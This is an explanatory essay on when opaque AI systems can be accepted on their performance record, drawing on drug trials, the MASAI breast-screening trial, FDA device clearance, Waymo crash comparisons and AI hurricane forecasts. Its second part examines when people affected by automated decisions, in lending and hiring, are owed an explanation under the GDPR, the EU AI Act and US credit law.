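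## Where have unexplained products and systems been accepted on their record?

Drug regulators have approved medicines that nobody can fully explain for decades, while aviation authorities are only starting to approve systems like that. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods since the mid-20th century and still don't know exactly why it works.

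### Trials in place of mechanisms

Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", usually randomised trials, that a new drug works. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to get either the drug or a placebo or the usual treatment. The two groups then differ, on average, only in their treatment. If one group does better by more than luck would explain, the drug is the cause, and showing this doesn't require a theory of how it works. If the mechanism is unknown, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the label to state this.

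Drug trials have the same statistical limits as other tests, so rare or slow harms may appear only after approval. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA had approved it, because a longer trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that regulators should judge medical AI in much the same way. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand nearly all the relevant causes. Medical theories are much less reliable. Every drug that enters development has some theory behind it, but only about one in ten reaches the market. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer with very extensive operations because they believed that removing more tissue would stop the cancer returning, until trials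 showed that this was false. London argues that if a hospital chooses a less accurate diagnostic system because people can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed as a result.

London doesn't think high accuracy on stored data is enough. He would restrict each system to the task on which researchers have validated it, just as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of the study, to compare the system with ordinary care. Hospitals would then keep checking its accuracy as their patients and practices changed.

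The hardest case for London's view comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated those with asthma as lower risk than others. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. Using such a model to decide who could safely go home would have endangered them. Caruana's team therefore preferred a less accurate model whose rules doctors could read and correct. London replies that the models correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use them to answer a different question.

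That reply is correct, but a hospital still has to notice the mistake. More testing on past records would not have revealed it, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. But a readable rule linking asthma to low risk looks wrong to any doctor. A prospective trial might also have exposed the problem, but only after some patients had gone without the care they needed.

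Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, object that a system's benefits depend on what doctors and patients do with its output. Doctors may ignore or misread an accurate system they don't understand, so a less accurate system they understand could save more lives. Researchers can test this possibility in a trial that compares how patients fare when their doctors are given each system.

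### How far the analogy with medicines goes

Medicines differ from AI systems in ways that affect how widely a trial result applies. A tablet made next year will contain the same molecule as the tablets in the trial, but a software company may release a new model every few months. Drug makers usually run randomised trials, while AI developers often rely on stored images. A drug acts in much the same way in Sweden and Michigan, but an AI system's results depend on local scanners, records and staff. The sepsis predictor, for instance, needed different alert thresholds in different health systems.

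Drugs with unknown mechanisms are also better understood than neural networks. Chemists know exactly what the molecule is, and pharmacologists measure how the body absorbs it, how quickly it is cleared and how its effects change with the dose. This helps them predict how the drug will affect patients unlike those in the trial, such as people with failing kidneys.

A regulator could meet most of these objections without an explanation of the model by requiring a frozen version, a randomised trial and a check at each new hospital. The lack of partial knowledge is harder to make up for, and is a good reason to demand evidence from a wider range of patients than a drug trial would include.

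*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) extends the argument to finance and criminal justice. It classifies systems by validity and explainability, and would accept "valid-opaque" systems if independent bodies tested them before and after release. Validation here means evidence that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. This is closer to a performance guarantee than to validation in engineering, which means checking whether the requirements suit the use. The paper also calls for developers to invest in explanation where the cost is reasonable, and to face liability for failures.

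Their two-by-two table treats validity as a yes-or-no property, but a regulator has to decide how low a failure rate must be and for whom. They give no figures and don't say how well anyone can establish the validity of a system that keeps changing. The argument is stronger for medicine than for criminal justice, because doctors eventually learn which screened patients had cancer, but a court that keeps someone in prison doesn't learn whether he would have reoffended.

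### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

Swedish researchers have tested an AI system much as London proposed. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading supported by AI. In the AI group, the system scored each woman's mammograms for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

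The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They include cancers that the screening missed, and they tend to be aggressive. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

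| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI support was not much worse than double reading, and defined "much worse" in advance as 20 per cent more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduced interval cancers by 12 per cent, but the confidence interval includes 1, so AI may not have reduced them.

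The clearest gains were in workload and detection. AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, and screening found 29 per cent more cancers. The published rates imply about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. But there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. The trial can't yet show how many of them were dangerous cancers that doctors can now treat earlier and how many would never have harmed the woman.

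None of these results required anyone to explain the AI's scores. A health authority can use the outcomes for about 53,000 women in each group to decide whether to accept the system. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the outcomes do not show how the AI would perform alone. A country where one radiologist already reads each mammogram would also need its own comparison.

### How the FDA clears AI devices

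Most AI devices reach American hospitals with much less evidence. Nearly all have taken the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety question. The maker supports this with test results, often from stored images that experts have labelled. The FDA calls the outcome "clearance" and uses "approval" only for a stricter review of the riskiest devices. A third route, De Novo, is for new types of device with low or moderate risk.

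In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects eye damage caused by diabetes, through the De Novo route. It was the first AI device that the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker ran a prospective trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, having set targets of 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity. The system achieved 87.2 per cent sensitivity and 90.7 per cent specificity.

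Such trials have been uncommon. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford University examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices and found that 126 had only retrospective evidence, drawn from existing data. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study. In 2024 Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reviewed 521 authorisations and found that 148 had been validated prospectively, 22 of them in randomised trials. Another 226 had no published clinical validation. The two teams classified studies differently, so the figures don't show a trend, but most devices in both reviews had no prospective evidence.

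A retrospective study can show that a model agrees with past diagnoses, but not whether doctors will follow its advice, overrule it or stop looking carefully. All three affected the outcomes in MASAI. Stored images also tend to come from a few hospitals, which makes it hard to detect when a model relies on shortcuts. The FDA therefore accepts many unexplained models, but seldom on a record like a drug's.

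Under American law, an explanation can also replace some of this review. Since 2016, software that gives doctors recommendations has fallen outside the FDA's device rules if it meets several conditions, including that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify.

The FDA can also review changes to a model before they are made. In December 2022, Congress authorised it to accept a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. Suppose a company sells a system that reads X-rays from three brands of scanner and wants to add a fourth. Its plan might require it to retrain the model, test it on 1,000 new images from all four brands, and release the update only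 if sensitivity on each brand is at least as high as the old version's. If the update passes, the company can release it without a new submission; otherwise, the old version stays in use.

This arrangement makes a changing model more like a drug with a fixed composition, because the FDA reviews the test that every version must pass. But the company runs the test itself, so a good plan requires new images for each attempt and a record of failed attempts, to guard against versions passing by luck.

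### The record of Waymo's driverless cars

Researchers compare the crash rates of driverless cars with those of human drivers because no one runs randomised trials of driverless cars on public roads. The most recent peer-reviewed study that Waymo lists is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by the company's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The human benchmark came from police reports and official mileage estimates for the same places, types of road and types of vehicle.

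Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96 per cent less frequent (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and crashes with airbag deployments were 91 per cent less frequent (76 to 98). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

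By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The cars had about three crashes of the more serious kind, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts that 95 per cent reduction anywhere from roughly 85 to 99 per cent. The mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to support a claim about deaths. However, their figure assumed no deaths over that distance, and Waymo's category combines deaths with serious injuries.

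*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. Companies at the time had to report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, whereas human drivers often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers would have had about 203, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent).

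Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure rests on two crashes. The estimate for cyclists is also weak because it rests on three collisions. Waymo's true rate for these could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to almost four times it.

### What to compare the cars with

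The size of the improvement depends heavily on the benchmark for human drivers. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. It also raises the human rate by almost half to account for unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, and rather than adjust for unreported crashes, they leave out Waymo's most minor incidents.

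Both approaches are defensible, but they should not be mixed. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90 per cent below its benchmark. Correcting the lower benchmark of 1.27 for unreported crashes would raise it to about 1.87 and shrink the reduction to 64 per cent. The periods also differ, so this calculation is rough. Waymo's cars do better than either benchmark, but a regulator who needed a particular margin of safety would have to decide which streets to count.

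Empty cars also affect the comparison. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo vehicle. This lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better, because fewer people could be hurt. The human benchmark also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it shows that replacing typical drivers would reduce crashes, but not that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person.

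The record also applies only to the kinds of roads where it was collected. These comparisons exclude freeways, so hundreds of millions of good miles on city streets did not reveal that the cars would enter closed freeway lanes, one of the faults behind Waymo's recall in November 2026. The comparisons also combine many versions of the software, so they describe how well the company has managed a series of changing systems, and the next version could be better or worse.

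Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, the cars are probably relatively good at intersections. The method covers every company that reports crashes, but a company could have an encouraging mix and still crash too often.

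### What the rules require as evidence

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum that coordinates vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for driverless cars. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, and must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the car poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report its performance in service, and the car must record safety-related data. Authorities can examine whether a simulator is credible before relying on its results.

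The central document is a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, explains that the manufacturer has to define the operational design domain, identify the hazards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft set no numerical limit on crashes and required no particular technology. The manufacturer therefore has to explain why the evidence supports its claim of safety, but not why each network weight has its value.

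The rules do require the car to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. This standard is stricter than the average driver used in the crash comparisons, and harder to measure. Waymo notes that nobody records how many miles unimpaired, attentive people drive, so researchers can't readily calculate their crash rate. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they had applied the phrase "competent and careful", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could compare the car with a model of a good driver or define the behaviour expected of one, so two manufacturers could meet the same rule with different evidence.

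Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same standard, "careful and competent human drivers", and adds that the vehicles should make the roads safer overall. Ministers can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The United States relies more on oversight after release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and as of March 2026, according to Sidley, no federal regulation specifically covered driverless systems. A bill introduced in February, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand the powers of NHTSA, the road safety regulator. NHTSA can already investigate defects and seek recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes. It does not require them to report mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. They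 recommend mandatory mileage reports for each month and location. This reform would cost little, and without it a regulator can't tell from crash counts whether a company's cars are becoming safer.

States can act faster. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, and Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service.

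### Scoring hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters have an easier task than doctors or road regulators because they can soon compare every forecast with what happened. The US National Hurricane Center predicts the position of a storm's centre and the strength of its winds up to five days ahead. Afterwards its staff work out the storm's actual course from satellite, aircraft and other observations. If Monday's forecast for Thursday put the centre 150 kilometres from its actual position, the three-day error is 150 kilometres. The staff average these errors over the season and compare them with those of a simple statistical model that uses only the storm's recent movement and the behaviour of past storms.

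They score every model this way, whether it solves the equations of physics or learned from past weather. The centre has used AI models since June 2025, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). On average, Google DeepMind's model is as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead, and the centre ranks it among its best tools. Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that, up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of the 2026 season's storms more accurately than the centre's official forecasts. Its advantage reached 30 per cent five days ahead, and it was about as good as the official forecasts at predicting storm strength.

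These scores are unusually trustworthy because forecasters record each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, rival models are scored on the same storms, and a forecast can't change a hurricane's course. The pneumonia models, by contrast, learned from outcomes that the hospitals' treatment had already changed. Medical researchers need randomised trials for the same reason, whereas forecasters can wait and compare the forecast with what the storm did.

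A season is still a small sample. The centre issues a new forecast every six hours, but 40 forecasts of one storm are not 40 independent tests, just as 40 images from one landing approach are not. An AI model could also do well on ordinary storms and badly on one that strengthens in a way its training data did not include. The forecasters limit this risk by comparing the AI's prediction with those of physical models before issuing their own forecast.

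### What makes a record good enough

In each of these cases, people can rely on a record because the task is defined, the outcomes become known and someone can stop the use.

| | Task | How outcomes become known | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Treat a named condition | Trials, then years of side-effect reports | The FDA or the maker |
| AI in breast screening | Sort mammograms for one or two readers | Cancers diagnosed over two years | The screening programme |
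| Driverless taxis | Drive in chosen areas | Crash reports, but mileage only if the company publishes it | NHTSA through recalls, states through permits |
| Hurricane models | Predict position and wind speed | Each storm's actual course, within days | The forecasters |

Being able to stop a system is useful only if evidence of a problem arrives in time. A forecaster can discount a model after one poor week, but MASAI's researchers had to wait two years for their main result. If a hospital had updated its AI every six months, it would have introduced three newer versions before the results for the original arrived.

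Someone also has to bear the risk while the record builds. Drug makers start with small groups of volunteers, and driverless car companies start with a human behind the wheel, so an early failure is likely to harm few people. Aviation regulators can't let a flight control network build a record this way, because a single failure could kill hundreds.

Many systems that make decisions about people never build up a full record. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the bank doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the model's error rate includes the loans that went bad but not the applicants it wrongly rejected.

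## When is an explanation owed to the person affected, however well the system performs?

Suppose a bank lent to a random sample of the people its model had rejected, to find out how many of its refusals were wrong, and 95 per cent of them failed to repay. About 950 of every 1,000 refusals would then be correct. This figure would interest the bank's regulator, but a woman among the 1,000 could not use it to work out whether she was one of the 50 or so mistakes, because it is the same for everyone. If the bank told her instead that it had counted two missed payments in March against her, she could check her records and perhaps find that the debt belonged to someone with the same name.

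A passenger deciding whether to board an aircraft needs only to know that the failure rate is low. But a woman who has been refused a loan needs grounds to contest a decision the bank has already made about her. These can be ordinary, such as the incorrect data and overlooked facts that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend as evidence. To find them, she has to know which facts the bank used.

There is also a moral objection to relying on statistics, even accurate ones. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. A spectator picked at random is more likely than not to have got in without paying, and a civil court normally needs no more proof than that. Yet it seems wrong to make him pay damages when the only evidence against him is what other people did. It would still seem wrong if 990 of the 1,000 had not paid.

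A loan is different because the bank has to predict something that hasn't happened yet, and it can only do so from other people's records. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) accept that such records can legitimately inform a forecast about one person, but argue that a good overall success rate isn't enough. The bank must also justify comparing the applicant with those people, and she must have a real chance to show that her circumstances differ. The objection is weaker for a forecast than for an accusation, but many decisions involve both. An employer who rejects an applicant as unreliable is judging her character as well as making a prediction.

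### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A person significantly affected by a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient, but her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

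The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it applied so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. One suitable method is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, notes that a detailed description of every step would fail for the same reason.

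Companies often refuse to explain a score, claiming that the method is a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't automatically exclude the customer's right to an explanation because a trade secret is at stake.

The judgment, as datenschutz notizen quotes it, refers to the procedure and principles "actually applied". A general account of how credit models work would therefore not be enough. A post hoc explanation that is not very faithful to the model arguably wouldn't be either, although the Court set no test for faithfulness. The explanation doesn't have to show that the procedure was good or the score accurate.

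Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when a human made the final decision. But its wording doesn't mention how the system arrived at its output.

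An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems in July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that it left the Act's general start date unchanged, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex delays the rules that define which Annex III systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027. It also exempts systems already in use before the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. On the most natural reading, someone refused a loan today formally has a right under Article 86 but can't yet use it.

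American law gives borrowers a narrower right, but it is much older and already in use. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send her an adverse action notice that gives the specific reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason such as "age of automobile" even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.

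The reasons a lender gives an applicant must be specific. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. It also can't just tick the closest reason on a standard form. The CFPB explains that a lender that considers references only from banks should write "insufficient bank references" in the notice rather than "insufficient credit references".

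| | Applies to | Requires | Does not expressly require |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Significant decisions made by automated means alone | Which personal data the company used, and how | The algorithm, or a defence of it |
| Article 86, EU AI Act | Significant decisions based on a listed high-risk system, including those a person makes | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | How the system reached its output |
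| US adverse action notice | Refusals and other adverse decisions on credit | The principal reasons, drawn from the factors the lender used | How or why a factor counted against the applicant |

A rejected job applicant in the United States has less protection. No general federal law requires an employer to give her reasons, although an employer who relies on a background report from an outside company normally has to give her a copy.

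### Reasons that comply but say little

Critics object that an explanation can satisfy the law and still be almost useless. Suppose a lender subject to the American rules awards points for three factors and approves anyone who scores at least 60, and an applicant scores 55.

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 30 |
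| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 14 |
| Payment history | 30 | 24 | 28 |
| Total | 55 | 61 | 72 |

The official interpretation lets the lender choose its reasons by finding where she scored furthest below the average, either of applicants who narrowly passed or of all applicants. Compared with those who narrowly passed, her largest shortfall is in length of residence (10 points, against 2 for income). Compared with all applicants, it is in income (10 points, against 9 for length of residence). Two lenders with identical models could therefore give her different main reasons, and both would comply. SHAP values depend on the choice of baseline in the same way.

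The notice also need not explain how a factor counted. It may give "length of residence" as the reason without saying that she has lived at her address for too short a time. If each year there is worth five points, it would be more useful to tell her that one more year would have raised her score to 60, enough for the lender to approve the loan. The EU Court of Justice suggested an explanation of this kind. But the lender could still choose which change to describe, because it could just as truthfully have told her how much more she needed to earn.

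A lender using a neural network has no table of points to consult, so it has to select the reasons with an attribution method, and these methods can credit the wrong inputs. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders must give adverse-action notices even when their algorithms are opaque (FedFin, *CFPB Demands Adverse-Action Notices No Matter AI Opacity*, 2022). The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with one on the use of standard forms and another on algorithmic scores in hiring (Federal Register, 2025).

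The withdrawal did not change the regulation, so a lender that invents reasons because its model is too complex to explain still breaks the rule. But it is less likely to be caught, because the bureau said in the same notice that it would reduce its enforcement to what statute requires. Other federal agencies and the states share some of the bureau's enforcement powers.

Applicants have also lost a way to challenge a model. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that harmed a protected group, such as women, even without intending to discriminate. Cooley lists three changes, and none concerns the duty to give reasons. Applicants now depend more on those reasons because statistics about a policy's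 effect on a group carry less legal weight.

Article 86 could produce equally thin explanations. An employer might write that software ranked the applicants, a recruiter considered the ranking, and relevant experience was the main element of the decision. That explanation would include everything the article requires, but a rejected applicant could do nothing with it. Courts will have to decide whether such an explanation is "meaningful". The standard in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling is sensible because it ties the explanation to the customer's ability to understand and challenge the decision. By that standard, the employer would at least have to tell the applicant which experience it had counted, so that she could point out a job it had missed.

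### How financial supervisors handle the conflict

Banking supervisors worry instead that a bank might lose money by relying on a model it doesn't understand. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, finds that few national authorities have issued specific guidance on managing the risks of models. Most of the existing guidance doesn't mention explainability, but its rules on documentation, validation and independent review assume that models can be explained, so banks would struggle to comply when using complex AI models.

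The paper concludes that supervisors may need to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks assess and manage the risks properly. It suggests two options for the models that banks use to calculate their regulatory capital, which is the capital they must hold to absorb losses. Supervisors could limit complex AI to certain kinds of risk, or they could apply an output floor, which limits how far a model can reduce the requirement. The Basel III rules set this floor at 72.5 per cent of the standard calculation. If the standard calculation gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million.

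Like a runtime monitor, the floor limits the harm from a wrong answer. This works well for depositors, who care about the bank's total losses, but it doesn't help a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her. Even if a supervisor accepts an opaque credit model as safe for the bank, using the model to refuse people loans may still be unlawful.

Guideline E-23 on model risk, from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, takes effect in May 2027 and explicitly covers AI models. Institutions have to rate each model's risk and apply stricter development, review and monitoring to riskier models. The guideline sets no maximum error rate and prescribes no explanation method, so each institution has to decide how much explanation a given use needs and defend that decision to OSFI.

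Many rules also rely on a human reviewer. Under the GDPR, a person subject to a fully automated decision can generally ask for someone to reconsider it. But a reviewer who sees only the model's answer has little basis for telling which decisions are wrong. If she overturned 50 of the bank's 1,000 refusals at random, she would correct two or three mistakes and make about 47 new ones. To do better, she needs information that the model lacked or a reason to doubt how it used the information it had.

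Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make flawed systems look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that the oversight works before they rely on it. A bank could test its oversight by planting known errors among its refusals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

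A nominal human reviewer can weaken a customer's rights, because the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions made without human involvement. The Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### When a prediction becomes a claim about character

Mukundan and colleagues think regulators should examine what an institution claims to know about a person, as well as how accurate its model is. In their main example, an employer uses a model to predict which applicants will stay in a job for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer rejects low scorers automatically. The employer is claiming that a low-scoring applicant will probably leave, that she lacks diligence, and that rejecting people like her improves recruitment,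 but accurate predictions support only the first claim.

The second claim concerns a hidden trait, which the employer's records don't contain. To see why accuracy can't establish it, suppose that 40 of 100 past employees left within a year and a model identifies all 40 correctly. Here are two accounts of their diligence:

| | 40 who left | 60 who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Account A | 40 not diligent | 60 diligent |
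| Account B | 8 not diligent, 32 diligent | 12 not diligent, 48 diligent |

In account A, people left because they lacked diligence. In account B, a fifth of those who left and a fifth of those who stayed lacked diligence, so diligence had nothing to do with leaving, and perhaps the people who left had been given the worst shifts. Both accounts fit the records perfectly, and the model is equally accurate under both.

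Mukundan and colleagues state the general point as an equation. Let o be everything the employer has recorded and z the hidden trait. Each account combines the known distribution of records, p(o), with its own assumption about how the trait relates to them, q(z | o):

p<sub>q</sub>(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

For any record o, the probabilities that q assigns to the possible traits z add up to one, so summing the joint probability over z gives p(o) whatever q is. The records therefore can't be used to tell which q is right, and collecting more of the same kind doesn't help. The employer needs other evidence, such as a direct test of diligence or a study of how it assigned shifts. Publishing the model's weights wouldn't help either, because they determine how the model turns records into a forecast and contain nothing more about the trait.

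A related error arises when a model omits a relevant factor. Suppose each extra point on an entrance test adds 0.5 to a student's university mark, and each step up in school quality adds 2. Suppose also that students who score a point higher come, on average, from schools 0.1 steps better. A model trained only on test scores will give each point a weight of 0.5 + (2 × 0.1), or 0.7. It may predict marks well, but 0.2 of that weight reflects the school. A university that read a low score as a limited capacity to learn would be penalising a student for attending a weaker school.

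Their remedy is a "Validity Case", in effect an assurance case for a claim about people. The institution states the claim behind its decision, gives evidence that its measurements mean what it says they mean, and shows that the evidence applies to the people it will judge. It also names who must answer a challenge and who can suspend the system. An assessor can then allow the use within stated limits, ask for more evidence, require the institution to withdraw or reword the claim, or suspend the system and have past decisions reconsidered.

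In the hiring example, the assessor would make the employer stop describing low scorers as lacking diligence, including in the reasons it gives to applicants. The employer also could not reject applicants automatically yet, because the model's good results come from people the employer had hired and may not hold for people it used to turn away. An applicant with a gap in her career could explain it, and the employer would have to consider whether comparing her with past staff still made sense.

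The argument about hidden traits is sound, but an institution can avoid much of it by claiming less. A bank can say that it predicts repayment and does not judge character. It would still have to show that its evidence applies to the applicant and that repayment is a fair basis for the decision, but this is easier than justifying a claim about character. Some claims about what a system measures are also easy to justify. Diabetic eye disease is visible in a photograph of the retina, so a system that detects it measures roughly what it is supposed to measure.

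Nobody has yet tested whether the Validity Case works in practice. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that assessors might not reach consistent decisions and that a completed template gives no assurance by itself. They set no universal accuracy threshold, which leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

### Do people explain themselves any better?

A bank manager who refuses a loan can always give a reason, but it may not be the real one. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenters then used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

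John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is a double standard to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. We don't expect a judge to explain how her neurons produced a decision, and her account of her own motives may be wrong. If society accepts her stated reasons, they argued, it should accept similar explanations from a machine. They have a point about some proposals, since a rule that banned every model with unexplained weights would also exclude every human decision-maker if the same standard were applied to people.

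Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that certain situations call for higher standards of transparency from algorithms than from people. Scale is one practical reason to agree. A prejudiced bank manager affects the customers of one branch, and anyone refused there can try another bank. If many banks buy the same scoring model, they may all refuse an applicant for the same mistaken reason.

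A model's explanation is also easier to check than a person's. A bank can rerun a frozen model on the same application with a different address in a fraction of a second, but it can't have a manager decide the application again with no memory of the first decision. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar argument about discrimination in 2018: with the right access, investigators can test an algorithm in ways they can't test a person. It is reasonable to require more of a model than of a person if the requirement is easier to meet.

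American credit law requires lenders to explain human decisions in much the same way as automated ones. When a person makes the decision, the reasons in the notice must relate to the factors that person reviewed in the applicant's record, just as a scoring system's reasons must relate to the factors it scored. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses her, the CFPB requires the reasons to come from the officer's assessment. Mukundan and colleagues also want human procedures to be scrutinized equally, and point out that an employer who replaces an AI score with interviews must still show that the interviews measure something relevant.

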